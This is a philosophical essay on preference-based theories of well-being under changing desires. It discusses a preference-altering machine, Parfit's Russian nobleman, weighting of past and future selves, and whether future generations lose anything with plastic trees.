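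### Preferences about a whole life

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, argues against "summative" theories, which add the strength of a person's fulfilled desires and subtract the strength of the unfulfilled ones. In his example, you are given a free lifetime supply of an addictive drug. The drug gives no pleasure, and the strong desire for it each morning becomes painful only if you don't get an injection within an hour. You would rather not have become an addict, and you will always regret it, but only mildly. On a summative theory, the thousands of strong desires you fulfill outweigh that one weak regret.

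Parfit argues that the morning desires can't be dismissed just because you would prefer not to have them. Someone in great pain strongly desires not to be in that state. She would also prefer not to have this desire, since a state she didn't dislike would not be painful. If unwanted desires didn't count, her pain could not be bad for her.

Parfit's own solution is to count only global preferences, which are about a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You prefer not to be an addict, both before the injection and after it. Your daily cravings don't count separately, because you took them into account when you formed that preference. Parfit also compares fifty superb years with an endless life that is barely worth living. The small daily satisfactions of the endless life would eventually add up to more than those of the fifty years. But he thinks he would probably prefer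 the fifty years whichever life he was leading, and he concludes that they would be better for him.

In both cases, the person has the same global preference whichever life he leads. Zinke's machine would change Nora's global preference too, so that she wanted above all to have exactly the life she has. Parfit discusses a smaller conflict of this kind. He stays at home to read *King Lear* and never regrets it, but he would never have regretted going to a party either. He suggests comparing the strength of the two preferences. If he would be very glad to have read the play but only mildly glad to have gone to the party, the play gives him the better evening. By the same rule, Nora should use the machine, because it would make her favour her new life more strongly than she could ever favour an ordinary one. One could avoid this conclusion by counting only the global preferences she has now.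 But then the priority given to existing preferences protects her, and the fact that they concern her whole life adds little.

### Priority for existing preferences

In *Social unity and primary goods* (1982), John Rawls objected more broadly to views on which people should want as much satisfaction as possible. He described a society in which everyone compares lives using a single formula, *w* = *u*(*x*, *y*), where *w* is a person's well-being, *x* is her circumstances, and *y* is her own features, including her desires and final aims. She can raise *w* by improving her circumstances or by altering herself, the two ways Zinke describes. Rawls called these people "bare persons" because they would be willing to "abandon attachments and loyalties" whenever this promised more satisfaction overall. He thought this idea of a person made psychological sense only for a hedonist, who judges every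 aim by the agreeable feeling it brings.

In *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, St. Jules develops the complaint with an example adapted from Richard Arneson. In it, Arneson is married to Sam and devoted to his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would make him drop all of these and want only to read about science. He would be more satisfied over his lifetime, though his life is already going very well. St. Jules doubts that we can really cherish people if we would give them up for whatever brought us more well-being. But a utilitarian might accept being a bare person, and St. Jules allows that Arneson may take the pill if he cares more about his own well-being than about Sam and the rest. The case is difficult when he does not want to take it.

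Zinke suggests a Preference Principle for such cases, under which we should try to satisfy the preferences people actually have and change them only if we can't. This fits teenage Ann, who cannot become a pop star. It also fits Dale Dorsey's example, quoted by St. Jules, of a pilot called Faith. She would become an astronaut if she took one last set of tests, but she could instead take a pill that made her content to stay on Earth. Dorsey thinks she owes it to herself to take the tests. The principle would keep Nora out of the machine as long as she could still get what she wants. But it gives less protection to people whose wants are hopeless, such as prisoners who will never be released, because it doesn't specify which ways of changing their wants are acceptable.

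Zinke also doubts that a preference view can justify the principle. The reasons that come to mind are that people should be autonomous, remain who they are, or shape their own preferences. On a preference view, none of these is good in itself.

Brian Barry's reply to Rawls offers a way around this. Barry thought it is good to satisfy the wants people actually have, which does not imply that it is good for more satisfied wants to exist. St. Jules calls such views preference-affecting and defends them by asking which preferences we would ignore. When a child refuses to see the dentist, we can overrule her for the sake of preferences she will have later either way. But Arneson will want a life of reading about science only if he takes the pill. If he refuses it, that preference never exists, so nobody has ignored it. If we leave him alone, we treat him as he wants throughout his life, but forcing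 the pill on him goes against his wishes at the time.

This is a better answer than Zinke expects, because it refers only to preferences. Its weakness is that Arneson's new wants are real once he has taken the pill, so a friend who then gives him a book on geology does him some good. A defender of the view must say that satisfying these wants gives the friend a reason to buy the book, but gave nobody a reason to offer him the pill. The defender must also give the new satisfactions no weight at all in deciding whether to create the wants. Suppose that Nora's original wants still counted after the machine had removed them, and that her new wants counted too. She would have satisfied wants of strength 42 and frustrated wants of strength 12, a balance of 30, which is still more than the 14 she would have if all her original wishes came true. St. Jules considers a compromise that allows manipulation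 only if the gain passes some threshold, and rejects it as still imposing too much on people. The operator could also pass any fixed threshold by making Nora's new wants stronger.

### Counting only frustration

Christoph Fehige's view would explain why creating a want and then satisfying it adds nothing. Fehige and Wessels (1998), in *Preferences*, share the belief that morality is essentially about welfare and that welfare is about preferences. In his own essay for the volume, Fehige imagines that we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish for exactly that. He thinks we have not done her a favour. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* summarises the view he draws from such cases as holding that a frustrated preference is bad, but a satisfied preference is no better than having no preference. Peter Singer has compared this to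 a ledger, in which creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit and satisfying it only cancels the debit.

If only frustration matters, as antifrustrationism holds, Nora's 40 points of new satisfaction are irrelevant. The machine would reduce her frustration from 12 to 0, but so would giving her everything she wants or removing her three unmet wants. The machine is then no longer better for her than complete success, but it is still better than partial success. If she publishes her novel but still has no dog and can't speak Italian, she is left with frustration of strength 7. Hardly anyone gets everything they want, so antifrustrationism will usually favour either the machine or removing unmet wants.

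To avoid this result, Fehige's view would have to count wants that people have lost. Nora's original wants would then contribute 12 points of frustration even after the machine had changed them, so using it would achieve nothing. This combination protects her, but it keeps Fehige's conclusion that a perfectly satisfied life is no better than never having existed, and that a life with a single unmet wish is worse. He accepts this, though many people who dislike the machine would not.

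### A child who has no preferences yet

Now suppose someone uses the machine on Nora's daughter instead of Nora, before the child has formed any preferences. With an ordinary upbringing, the daughter would grow up with, say, satisfied wants of total strength 14 and frustrated wants of strength 6. With the machine, she would have satisfied wants of strength 40 and no frustrated ones.

She has no higher-order preferences for the operator to violate or to change first. She also has no attachments to abandon, and the machine would give her very strong ones. Rawls could still object that if the machine ran continuously and changed her wants whenever the facts changed, she would never stay loyal to anything. But if the operator ran it once and switched it off, her attachments could be as steady as anyone else's.

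Global preferences don't help her. She would approve of whichever life she led, and Parfit's rule favours the machine because her approval would be stronger with it. If we count only the preferences people already have, hers give no reason for or against using the machine. We might also count any preferences she would have either way. If she would want food and company in both lives, the operator would have to make sure she got them, but this wouldn't protect any want she would form only with an ordinary upbringing. Antifrustrationism favours the machine, since using it would spare her 6 points of frustration. Counting lost wants makes no difference, because she has not lost any.

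A defender of a preference view cannot object to the machine just because it gives the child wants she did not choose. Parents do this all the time, and they often encourage wants they expect the child to be able to satisfy. The defender could say that the machine is worse because it bypasses the child's own experience and judgement, but would then have to explain why that matters if nobody has a preference about it.

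Nora may well have such a preference. If she wants her daughter to develop her tastes and loyalties through her own experience, using the machine frustrates that preference, and a preference view must count it. But the preference is Nora's, and the view has to weigh it against everything the machine would give her daughter. Under the concurrence requirement, the operator could also remove the objection by using the machine on Nora first.

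## A Russian nobleman who expects to lose his ideals

Nora's machine changed her wants from outside and all at once. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a man who expects his wants to change just from getting older. He is a young socialist nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of the man asking for her consent as only his "corrupted later self".

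In middle age he does ask. He is thinking clearly, and he tells his wife that he releases her from the promise. She has to decide which of his two preferences to act on.

The peasants presumably want the land, and there are so many of them that counting everyone's preferences might settle the matter regardless of what the nobleman wants. But the same conflict can arise over things that affect only one person, so we should also ask what follows from his preferences alone. Philosophers have proposed several rules, some about what is good for a person and others about what it is rational for him to choose. A rule that works for one purpose may fail for the other. To compare them, suppose that he inherits at thirty, loses his ideals at forty and lives to seventy, and that revoking the document would bring the land back to him.

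### Wanting something while one has it

The concurrence requirement, which counts a preference only if the person holds it at the time it is fulfilled, supports the older man. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, defends it with the example of a man who has always wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party. A week beforehand, his tastes change for good and he wants easy listening. If his friends play rock and roll anyway, they force on him something he no longer wants. Richard Brandt once defended a desire theory of welfare but gave up all such theories because of the problem of changing desires. Heathwood thinks concurrence solves this problem. The rule gives the right answer about the party, and also about someone who wants to play pushpin, a trivial game, today but will want poetry from tomorrow until he dies. A permanent supply of poetry would be better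 for him than a permanent supply of pushpin, even if he says otherwise today.

The nobleman's preference fits the rule less well than a taste in music does. Between thirty and forty he wants the peasants to have the land, and from forty onwards he wants it himself. If each preference counts only while he holds it, the best arrangement for him would be to give the peasants the land for ten years and then take it back. But as a young man he wanted the peasants to keep the land for good, and he made his wife promise because he foresaw that he would later want it back.

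It is also unclear what the rule excludes. Heathwood admits he has not settled whether a present desire about the future can ever count as concurrent. At thirty, the nobleman wants it to be true that his family will never own the land again. If that is already true when he wants it, his preference seems to count. A defender of the rule could disallow this rewording, but would then have to exclude most of what people want when they plan their lives.

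Heathwood prefers a different theory, which avoids this difficulty by counting only whether a person believes he is getting what he wants. The young man then benefits from his confidence that the peasants will keep the land, and the older man benefits from believing that he has it back. His wife could benefit both of them by making the promise and later breaking it. This may reasonably describe how each of them feels about his life, but it leaves out that the young man wanted the peasants to have the land and would not have accepted a comforting belief as a substitute. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends a stricter view, on which a person benefits only while he wants something, has it and is aware of having it. On that view the young man gains nothing from a false belief, but fulfilling his wishes about the years after forty still doesn't benefit him.

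### Preferences he no longer has

If past preferences count too, the young man has a claim on what happens after he changes. He arranged for his wife to act on his preference even if he lost it, so unlike the would-be skydiver's wish, it did not depend on his still holding it.

The best support for counting such preferences comes from cases about the dead. Parfit imagines that he spends fifty years working to save Venice, and that a flood destroys the city after his death. He thinks it is plausible to claim that his life went less well than people had believed, because his work was in vain, but also plausible to deny this. If a preference can still matter when the person who had it no longer exists, it seems odd that it should stop mattering when he is alive but has lost interest.

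Parfit then changes the example so that he loses interest while he is alive. For fifty years his two strongest desires are that Venice survive and that he be one of the people who save it, and he makes regular payments to a preservation fund. Then he develops a new passion and stops caring about the city. He could spend the money on things he wants now. But he has only a few years left, and if both the strength and the duration of a desire count, his fifty years of devotion may outweigh everything he still wants. It would then be irrational for him to stop paying, even though he no longer wants to pay and never will again. Parfit expects this conclusion to embarrass anyone who defends the view that a rational person does what is best for himself.

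R. M. Hare's example is a man who wanted to be a train driver when he was seven. If past preferences count, he has some reason to drive trains as an adult, and the more passionately he wanted it as a boy, the stronger that reason is. Hare's own version of the concurrence requirement removes the reason, because the boy's wish was about his adulthood, and by then he no longer had it.

One could try to count only some past preferences. Parfit considers the suggestion that a person may ignore a desire if he lost it by changing his mind about what is worth wanting. Someone who came to think that Venice did not deserve saving could then ignore his earlier desire to save it. But from the age of seven until he was twenty-four, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, and he lost that desire without coming to think any less of poetry. On this suggestion he would still have a strong reason to write poems,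 which he thinks most people would find hard to believe.

The suggestion is still useful in the nobleman's case, because he could have lost his ideals in two ways. He may have watched other estates break up and concluded that the peasants ended up worse off. He then has a reason to reject the judgement behind his old preference, and his wife can take his new view seriously as something he has learned. Or he may still think that the peasants have the better claim but have grown fond of being rich, in which case the change is a corruption by his own standards. Parfit makes an exception for corruption when he allows people to ignore desires they have abandoned. The exception is hard to apply when the two selves disagree about values and not about facts. The young man would call the change a corruption and the older man would say he had grown up, and whether the old preference still counts depends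 on which of them is right.

### The values he holds when he chooses

The nobleman signs the document because he thinks his present ideals are right. Parfit argues that he could hardly do otherwise. Parfit borrows an example from Thomas Nagel about a young man who values spontaneity, sex, frequent risks and strong emotions, and who believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. If the young man gives his future values the same weight as his present ones, he has to treat both as mere tastes, like preferences for different foods. He should then not sign petitions or join political movements that might embarrass him in middle age, unless an impartial calculation shows that the benefits are large enough.

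Parfit thinks this is irrational for anyone who believes that some values are better justified than others. A person can say that he used to disbelieve something true, or that he may one day stop believing it, but he cannot honestly say that it is true and he doesn't believe it now. Similarly, he cannot give equal weight to what he now thinks worthwhile and what he now thinks contemptible. Expecting to grow wiser makes no difference, because if he knows which view he will later reach and thinks it will be better justified, he has in effect already changed his mind.

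This argument covers values and ideals but not every preference. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. Erik would love the trip now but probably won't enjoy it at ninety. If only his preferences at the time of choice counted, he should pay. Paying seems foolish, because his love of fast rides does not rest on a belief that ninety-year-olds ought to go on them. The person in Heathwood's example who wants pushpin for one more day would make the same mistake if he gave up poetry for it.

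Pettigrew also describes Fernando, who resembles the nobleman more closely. Fernando's pension scheme lets him commit irreversibly to giving 10 percent of his payments to effective charities after he retires. He now wants to sign up, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Parfit's argument supports signing up if Fernando thinks his later preference will be mistaken. If he thinks both uses of the money are reasonable and he just happens to favour charity now, the argument gives him no special authority over his retired self, who will have to live on what is left.

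Even for ideals, the rule helps only the person who is choosing. Under it, the nobleman should sign at thirty and ask for the land back at fifty, since he should act on the values he holds at each age. His wife would get conflicting instructions from the younger and the older man, with no way to decide between them. The young man might also doubt that his view is right just because he holds it now. Parfit takes this doubt seriously but points out that if the young man has no reason to trust his present values over those he will hold at fifty, he has no better reason to trust them over the values of other thoughtful people. He would then have to give weight to their values as well as to his own at different ages.

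### Treating every time alike

A person might reply that all his preferences are his, and that when he holds a preference is a poor reason to ignore it. This argument is attractive because people who neglect their future usually regret it, but it is difficult to apply only to the future. Parfit asks why someone who can ignore what he wanted in the past, because he no longer wants it, must give full weight to what he will want in the future, which he doesn't want now either. If time makes no difference, his past preferences count too, and he should go on paying for Venice.

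A calculation shows a further problem. Suppose we can measure how strongly the nobleman favours each option at each age. Suppose also that he rates giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 0 when young, and giving it away at 2 and keeping it at 9 when older.

| | Giving the land away | Keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Young self's rating | 10 | 0 |
| Later self's rating | 2 | 9 |
| Average with equal weights | 6 | 4.5 |
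| Average with weights of one quarter and three quarters | 4 | 6.75 |

If his young and later selves get equal weight, giving scores (10 + 2) ÷ 2 = 6 and keeping scores (0 + 9) ÷ 2 = 4.5, so his wife should refuse to revoke the document. If the young self gets a quarter of the weight and the later self gets three quarters, giving scores 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 and keeping scores 0 + 6.75 = 6.75, so she should agree to revoke it.

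Both sets of weights are equal in some sense. The first gives the same weight to each of his two outlooks. The second gives the same weight to each year after he inherits, ten of which he spends as a socialist and thirty as a contented landowner. Someone who says that all times should count equally probably means the second, and so favours whichever outlook lasts longer. This seems right for a taste in music but is less convincing for ideals, since the young man would not think his cause any worse if he expected to abandon it sooner.

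### Weighting one self against another

Pettigrew does not insist on equality. He began working on the problem while deciding whether to adopt a child, which he thought might change what he valued. He proposes that in such decisions a person should treat himself as what Pettigrew later called "a corporate entity, a collective". The members are his past, present and future selves, and the value of each outcome is a weighted average of the values they give it. The person uses his present beliefs to judge how likely each outcome is, since his earlier and later selves need a say only about what matters.

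His main example is Aneri, who must choose between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She now rates the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5, because conservation gives her a little more room to direct her own work. But people tend to take on the values of their workplace. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will then rate the police job at 10. If she goes into conservation, her values will stay the same. Suppose she ignores her past and gives her present self a weight of α and her future self a weight of 1 − α. Conservation is worth 5 whatever α is, and the police job is worth 3α + 10(1 − α). She should join the police if α is below 5/7, or about 71 percent, and choose conservation if α is higher.

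The nobleman's case has a corresponding threshold. If his young self has a weight of *w*, giving is worth 10*w* + 2(1 − *w*) and keeping is worth 9(1 − *w*). The two are equal when *w* is 7/17, or about 41 percent. The young man can win with slightly less than half of the weight because he cares more about the difference between the options than the older man does, with ratings 10 points apart rather than 7.

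That result depends on measuring both selves on the same scale. Pettigrew compares this to temperature, since nobody would average Celsius readings from one hemisphere with Fahrenheit readings from the other. Doubling the older man's ratings to 4 and 18 leaves his own preferences unchanged, but it reverses the result. With equal weights, keeping the estate then beats giving it away by 9 to 7. To say which figures are right, we need to know whether a socialist's devotion to the peasants is stronger than a landowner's attachment to his estate. Pettigrew has a chapter on how to make such comparisons.

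The weights are harder to justify than the scale. If the nobleman weights his selves by how closely they resemble him in memory, character and aims, then at thirty he has a reason to discount the landowner who will have lost his ideals. But at fifty he will have the same reason to discount the socialist, so the weights will change as he ages, and his wife will again have two answers. Fixed weights avoid this, but somebody has to choose them, and each self would prefer weights that favour his own view. Averaging is still an improvement on the simpler rules, most of which are special cases of it. Counting only preferences at the time of choice, for example, gives every other self a weight of zero, and the calculation shows how much the result depends on that assumption.

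### Choices that decide what one will want

In the example so far, the nobleman's ideals fade whatever he does, but they might depend on his decision. If he gives the land away and lives modestly among the peasants, he may remain a socialist. If he keeps it, years of managing the estate may turn him into a landowner who is glad he kept it. Either way, he would later approve of the choice he made.

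Bykvist discusses choices of this kind in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007). A philosopher can take a teaching post in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and he will prefer whichever life he chooses. In another example, someone will wish he were single if he marries and married if he doesn't. Telling either of them to go by what he will actually prefer does not help. The philosopher would have to know which life he was going to choose before he could work out which was better, and by then there would be nothing left to decide.

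Full information may not help either. People who value marriage for religious reasons don't usually think its value depends on whether they will still want it later. Two possible selves could therefore know all the facts about both lives and still have different ideals.

Bykvist's solution is to ask how strongly a person would favour each life if he were leading it, and to ignore what he would think of it if he were leading the other. Suppose someone would rate both lives at −20 if he led the first and at 20 if he led the second. He wouldn't prefer one life to the other in either case, but it would be absurd to call them equally good for him, since he would hate living the first and love living the second.

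The solution has a surprising consequence when a person's ranking stays the same but her general attitude changes. Bykvist's figures for such a case would fit a woman deciding whether to marry.

| | Her attitude to single life | Her attitude to married life |
|---|---|---|
| If she stays single | 0 | −2 |
| If she marries | 8 | 6 |

She will prefer being single whether or not she marries. But if she stays single she will feel neutral about her life (0), and if she marries she will like it (6). Bykvist compares these two attitudes and concludes that marriage is better for her. Any regret she feels if she marries does not change this, because the 6 measures her attitude to her whole life, including the regret. He accepts that this means giving up the idea that a person's preference between two lives determines which is better for her. A preference view can agree with him only if it counts how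 much people favour the life they have, not just how they rank the alternatives.

Bykvist's rule also favours options that would make a person more enthusiastic about the resulting life. If keeping the estate would make the nobleman love his life with a strength of 9, and giving it away would make him love it with a strength of 8, he should keep it, even though he is now a socialist who finds landlords contemptible. An option with a strong enough effect on his wants would amount to the preference adjustment machine. Bykvist assumes that the attitudes he compares are rational and autonomous, which may exclude the machine but would not exclude an ordinary landowner who slowly got used to his position. Pettigrew discusses a related worry that L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised about nudges, which steer people towards a choice without forcing them. A person may approve of a nudge afterwards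 only because the choice it led to changed her values, in which case her approval does little to justify it.

Bykvist's model does not solve the original problem, because Bykvist assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life. If the nobleman would lose his ideals at forty even after giving the land away, no single figure would show how strongly he favours that life. We would still have to decide how much weight to give the years before and after the change.

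### What his wife owes to each of them

Ordinarily, the person who received a promise can cancel it, even if its terms say otherwise. Parfit gives the example of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order to the contrary. If he then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. The exceptions are cases where something clouds the person's judgement, as when a smoker begs a friend for a cigarette after making the friend promise never to give her one. But the nobleman is thinking clearly, so his wife needs some other reason to refuse him.

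Parfit suggests that she may believe the man she made her promise to is, in a sense, no longer there. He holds that a person's survival over time consists only in physical and psychological continuity, and that the psychological connections between someone's earlier and later life can be stronger or weaker. When they are weak, we can speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife loves the young man she married, and she may feel that she would betray him by doing what her husband now asks. Parfit finds this way of thinking natural and compares her promise to one made to someone who has since died. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) replies that the case is more complex than he envisages and that the world he describes might be far harder to live in than he allows. One difficulty is that if the young man has gone, his wife has to wonder whether she is still married and whether the vows he made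 to her still apply.

Her husband's two selves are also connected in ways that two strangers are not, which is why it can be reasonable to accept a hardship in one part of a life for a benefit in another. Most people think it can be fair to impose a hardship on a child for his own greater benefit as an adult, but unfair to impose it for the similar benefit of his younger brother. Parfit thinks this difference matters less if the child has few psychological connections to the adult he will become. When the connections are strong, the person who bears the hardship and the person who benefits share enough of a life that the benefit can make up for the hardship.

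Memory is one of these connections. The older man remembers what it was like to be a socialist and why he thought the peasants deserved the land. He can compare both outlooks from experience, whereas the young man could only guess how he would feel at fifty. This gives the older man's judgement some extra authority, provided he remembers his old reasons fairly and hasn't stopped thinking about them.

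Responsibility also connects the young nobleman to the older landowner, who signed the document himself and so can't complain that a stranger gave away his inheritance. But Parfit thinks responsibility can weaken as a person changes. He imagines a ninety-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize who confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl when he was twenty. Parfit thinks this man may no longer deserve punishment. Forgetting the crime does not seem to be enough, in his view, and changes of character matter more. If the nobleman has changed as much as the prizewinner, it is also less fair to hold him to a decision he made at thirty.

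Finally, people can make promises about their own future actions. Without this power they could not marry, borrow money or commit to any long project, and the young man uses it when he gives his wife the right to refuse him. But Parfit thinks the power may be limited. A man can clearly promise to help his wife and all her later selves, just as he can promise to help her children. It is less clear that he can bind his own later selves, since one might object that a promise commits only the person who makes it.

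These connections give the wife a reason to take the promise seriously without making it absolute. If her husband has learned that the gift would harm the peasants, the young man would have wanted to know this too, so she can consent without betraying him. If he has only grown used to comfort, he still remembers what he promised and why, so she can fairly hold him to it. The connections give her less guidance if he has sincerely come to hold different values, because she can't defend either choice without deciding whose values are better or how much weight each self should have. She can at least ask a man who remembers both sides of the question, which nobody can do when the change happens between generations.

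## Plastic trees and generations who never miss real ones

Unlike the Russian nobleman, who could remember the ideals he had lost, people who grow up in a changed world have no earlier ideals to remember. Environmental writers took up this problem in the 1970s, asking whether later generations would lose anything by inheriting a largely artificial world if they did not mind it.

### Teaching people to want what is cheap

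Martin Krieger's article "What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?" appeared in *Science* in 1973. Zwarthoed's *Should Future Generations be content with Plastic Trees and Singing Electronic Birds?* quotes his guess that there is "very little wrong with them". Krieger argues that people experience nature in ways their society has taught them. Governments can deliberately influence this teaching, so they can help people learn to want surroundings that cost much less to provide. Plastic trees could then give most people the feeling of being in nature. Like Zinke's machine, this method changes wants to fit the world, but it is gentler and would work most easily on people who had not yet formed a taste for forests.

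Sagoff (1974) describes L. D. Beachene of Oklahoma City, who spent $7,000 on artificial turf and fake shrubs. His neighbours thought he was crazy until a drought ruined every lawn but his. Beachene is an easy case for a preference view because he knew what grass was like, chose plastic anyway, and could presumably change his mind. Someone who has seen only plastic trees has not chosen them over real ones.

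Krieger's psychological claim holds up fairly well. Zwarthoed reports that culture and education shape the wish for contact with nature, and that the evidence so far gives more support to an inborn fear of plants and animals than to biophilia, the inborn attraction to living things that some evolutionary theorists propose. Such an attraction would limit how far tastes could change. Krieger's argument is weaker where it moves from what governments can teach to what they should teach. That step assumes that only satisfaction matters, so the cheapest way of producing it is best. The economist Robert Solow came close to this assumption when he wrote that we owe our successors "a general capacity to create well-being, not any particular thing". According to Zwarthoed, some readers think Krieger merely spelled out what preference utilitarianism implies, while others, including Sagoff, think the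 implication is absurd enough to refute the theory.

Laurence Tribe, a law professor, replied in the Yale Law Journal in 1974 and published a later version of his essay in *When Values Conflict*. He thought Krieger was unusual only in being so explicit, since artificial turf was already replacing grass in stadiums and around swimming pools. Tribe objected to treating human wants as fixed and valuing nature only as a means of satisfying them. Under that approach, someone who feels an obligation to protect a wilderness has to argue that hikers enjoy it, and the argument fails once a substitute gives hikers the same enjoyment. Tribe also thought that people who always argue this way may gradually stop feeling the obligation, in which case policy analysts who claim to take wants as they find them are changing them.

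Someone who holds a preference view can accept his point about wants, though not his suggestion that we might have obligations to nature itself. If a decision about a forest will also affect how much people care about forests, we cannot treat how much they care as a fixed quantity to measure first and then use to make the decision.

### Barry's objection

Barry (1999), in *Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, uses the plastic trees to work out what each generation owes the next. His argument goes roughly like this:

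1. Human beings are fundamentally equal, and the date of a person's birth does not make her claims any weaker.
2. Nobody is responsible for the state of the planet at her birth, so it is unjust to leave later people worse off than we are, unless they bring this on themselves.
3. To tell whether they are worse off, we need to know what we should be preserving. It cannot be the satisfaction of wants. People might learn to be satisfied with artificial grass, plastic trees and electronic birds, and we would still believe that "something horrible would have happened" to them.
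4. Nor can it be the chance to live a good life as *we* understand it, because people should form their own ideas of a good life, and choosing for them would be presumptuous and unfair.
5. We should therefore leave them the opportunity to live well by their own standards. This requires a world that can support many ways of life. It must provide food, clean water, housing, health care and education, and also the possibility of living where consumer demand has not taken over nature entirely.

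The third and fourth steps are hard to reconcile. Our horror at people who don't miss birdsong seems to come from our own idea of a good life, which, according to the fourth step, we shouldn't impose. Barry can answer that he is only keeping an option open, but then he has to explain what people lose by not having an option they would never have used.

### Whether preferences alone can support it

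Zwarthoed adds details to the example to make this question as hard as possible. In her version, all other plants and animals are extinct and nobody can bring them back, but people are as well off as the Western middle and upper classes are today. Machines hold the soil in place, absorb carbon and make protein. Anyone bored with plastic trees can explore simulations of fantastic worlds. Everyone's preferences are as well satisfied as they would have been if those plants and animals still existed.

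One could still defend keeping the birds as insurance, since we do not know what later people will want, and the more options we leave, the likelier they are to find it. Zwarthoed objects that this treats their wants as independent of what we leave them. If people come to like whatever they have, a single option would do. Her objection works for her example, where she assumes that wants adapt, but in practice we can't be sure that they will. Since extinction is permanent, even a modest chance that later people would want birds gives a preference view some reason to keep them.

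Barry's appeal to opportunities does not settle the matter either. If we count options, a world that loses the golden-cheeked warbler but gains a vaccine against the common cold may offer as many opportunities as before. Sen showed that such counting is odd, because it treats someone who must choose between bad, terrible and disastrous options as having as much freedom as someone with three excellent ones. If we instead value a set of options by the one that people like best, we are again judging by preference satisfaction, and the plastic trees are acceptable by that standard.

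Zwarthoed's own solution relies on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that autonomous people need options varied enough to let them use the physical, emotional, imaginative and intellectual capacities that humans have an innate drive to exercise. She argues, partly from psychological research, that contact with living things develops these capacities in ways nothing else does. If the drive is real, a preference view might be able to use this argument too, because people in a world without animals could be restless without knowing why. But Zwarthoed thinks it would be wrong to leave them such a world even if it satisfied all their preferences, so on her view something besides satisfying preferences must matter.

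That leaves the preferences of people living now. Clark (2020) quotes Barack Obama lamenting that there might be no more glaciers in Glacier National Park, and that this was "not the America I want to pass on". Very many people have wishes like this, and a preference view must count them unless it adopts the concurrence requirement, but they may still be outweighed. Suppose a forested valley has a thousand inhabitants in each generation. Everyone alive today has a preference of strength 6 that the forest last for ever. Clearing it would pay for medicine that satisfies a further preference of strength 1 for each later inhabitant, none of whom will miss the trees. Clearing the forest would frustrate preferences worth 6,000 in total and satisfy preferences worth 1,000 in each later generation, so from the seventh onwards the satisfied preferences outweigh the frustrated ones. One could count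 today's wish again for each generation it concerns, but then a single wish about the distant future could outweigh almost anything.

Even if today's wishes did prevail, they would support a different complaint from Barry's. He thinks something horrible has happened to the people who do not miss the birds, whereas here the people with a grievance would be those of us who wanted the birds to survive. So someone who holds a preference view may be able to agree with Barry that we should save the birds, but not for his reason.

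### How generations differ from one person's selves

The nobleman's wife could appeal to a promise her husband remembered and a document he had signed. People who never knew a forest promised nothing, and know of our reasons only through whatever records we leave. Compensation doesn't carry over from one person to another either. If we use up the forests to build ourselves better houses, our comfort does not make up for what later people lack.

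We can also influence what people two centuries from now will want, but they can't influence us, as Meyer (2008) points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*. The nobleman and his wife could at least argue, but the entry notes that people who are not alive at the same time cannot cooperate or exchange anything.

The people of the treeless world have given nothing up, and none of them has a higher-order preference against having grown up indifferent to trees. Some of their ancestors may have had such a preference about them, as Nora did about her daughter. This difference is clearest when the generations never meet. Zwarthoed observes that distant ancestors cannot teach anyone values and can only leave resources, which their successors may use in unexpected ways, such as by turning churches into libraries. Real generations overlap, so parents pass on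 both a landscape and an attitude to it.

A further difference is that our choices affect *which* people will exist. Parfit called the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if her parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A large change in policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a century or two, there may be nobody alive who would have existed under the other policy.

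Suppose that we let the forests disappear and that Hanna is born into the treeless world in 2150. She enjoys her life. If we had kept the forests, she would never have been born, so it is hard to say that we made her worse off. Some philosophers have concluded that we cannot harm distant generations at all. Barry (1999) sees a similar difficulty in Mill's definition of justice, which requires an "assignable person who is wronged". Future people can scarcely be assignable, so nobody could treat them unjustly under that definition. Barry does not accept the requirement.

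A view that judges outcomes by how well they satisfy preferences avoids this part of the problem, because it can compare two outcomes whether or not the same people exist in both. But plastic trees do well in that comparison if the people living with them never miss real ones.

The problem does more damage to St. Jules's defence of existing preferences, which protects only the wants that a person has now or will have whichever option we choose. Our choice will affect who is born, so no one alive two centuries from now would exist, or want anything, under both options. We could still say that *whoever* lives then will want to eat and be healthy, and protect those wants, but this doesn't extend to a love of forests, which people will have only if we leave them some.

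### Which complaints about adaptation survive

Several of the faults critics found in the fox's attitude disappear when preferences change across generations. Breakey's fox still secretly wanted the grapes, but someone who has never seen a real tree has no longing to suppress, unless biophilia is stronger than the evidence suggests. Colburn's worry about hidden influences mostly disappears too, because a government could tell every schoolchild that it put up plastic trees because they were cheap, and the children would probably still like them.

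Ignorance is still a good reason to doubt a preference. If later people are indifferent to forests because they think forests were dull and full of disease, we learn little about what they would want if they knew better. It also still makes sense to favour, as Elster does, the judgement of people who have tried both alternatives, but once a species is extinct, nobody can try both. On a preference view, this is a reason to keep at least some forest, so that people can find out whether they like it.

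The problem of the farm labourer, who came to love wherever he lived, applies here too. If we clear the forests, our descendants will approve of plastic trees, but their approval will not show that we were right. Nor would the gratitude of people who grow up among forests show that we were right to keep them, since they will love forests largely because they grew up there. Planners therefore cannot justify a choice by citing the approval they expect it to create, but this does not show that the treeless world is worse.

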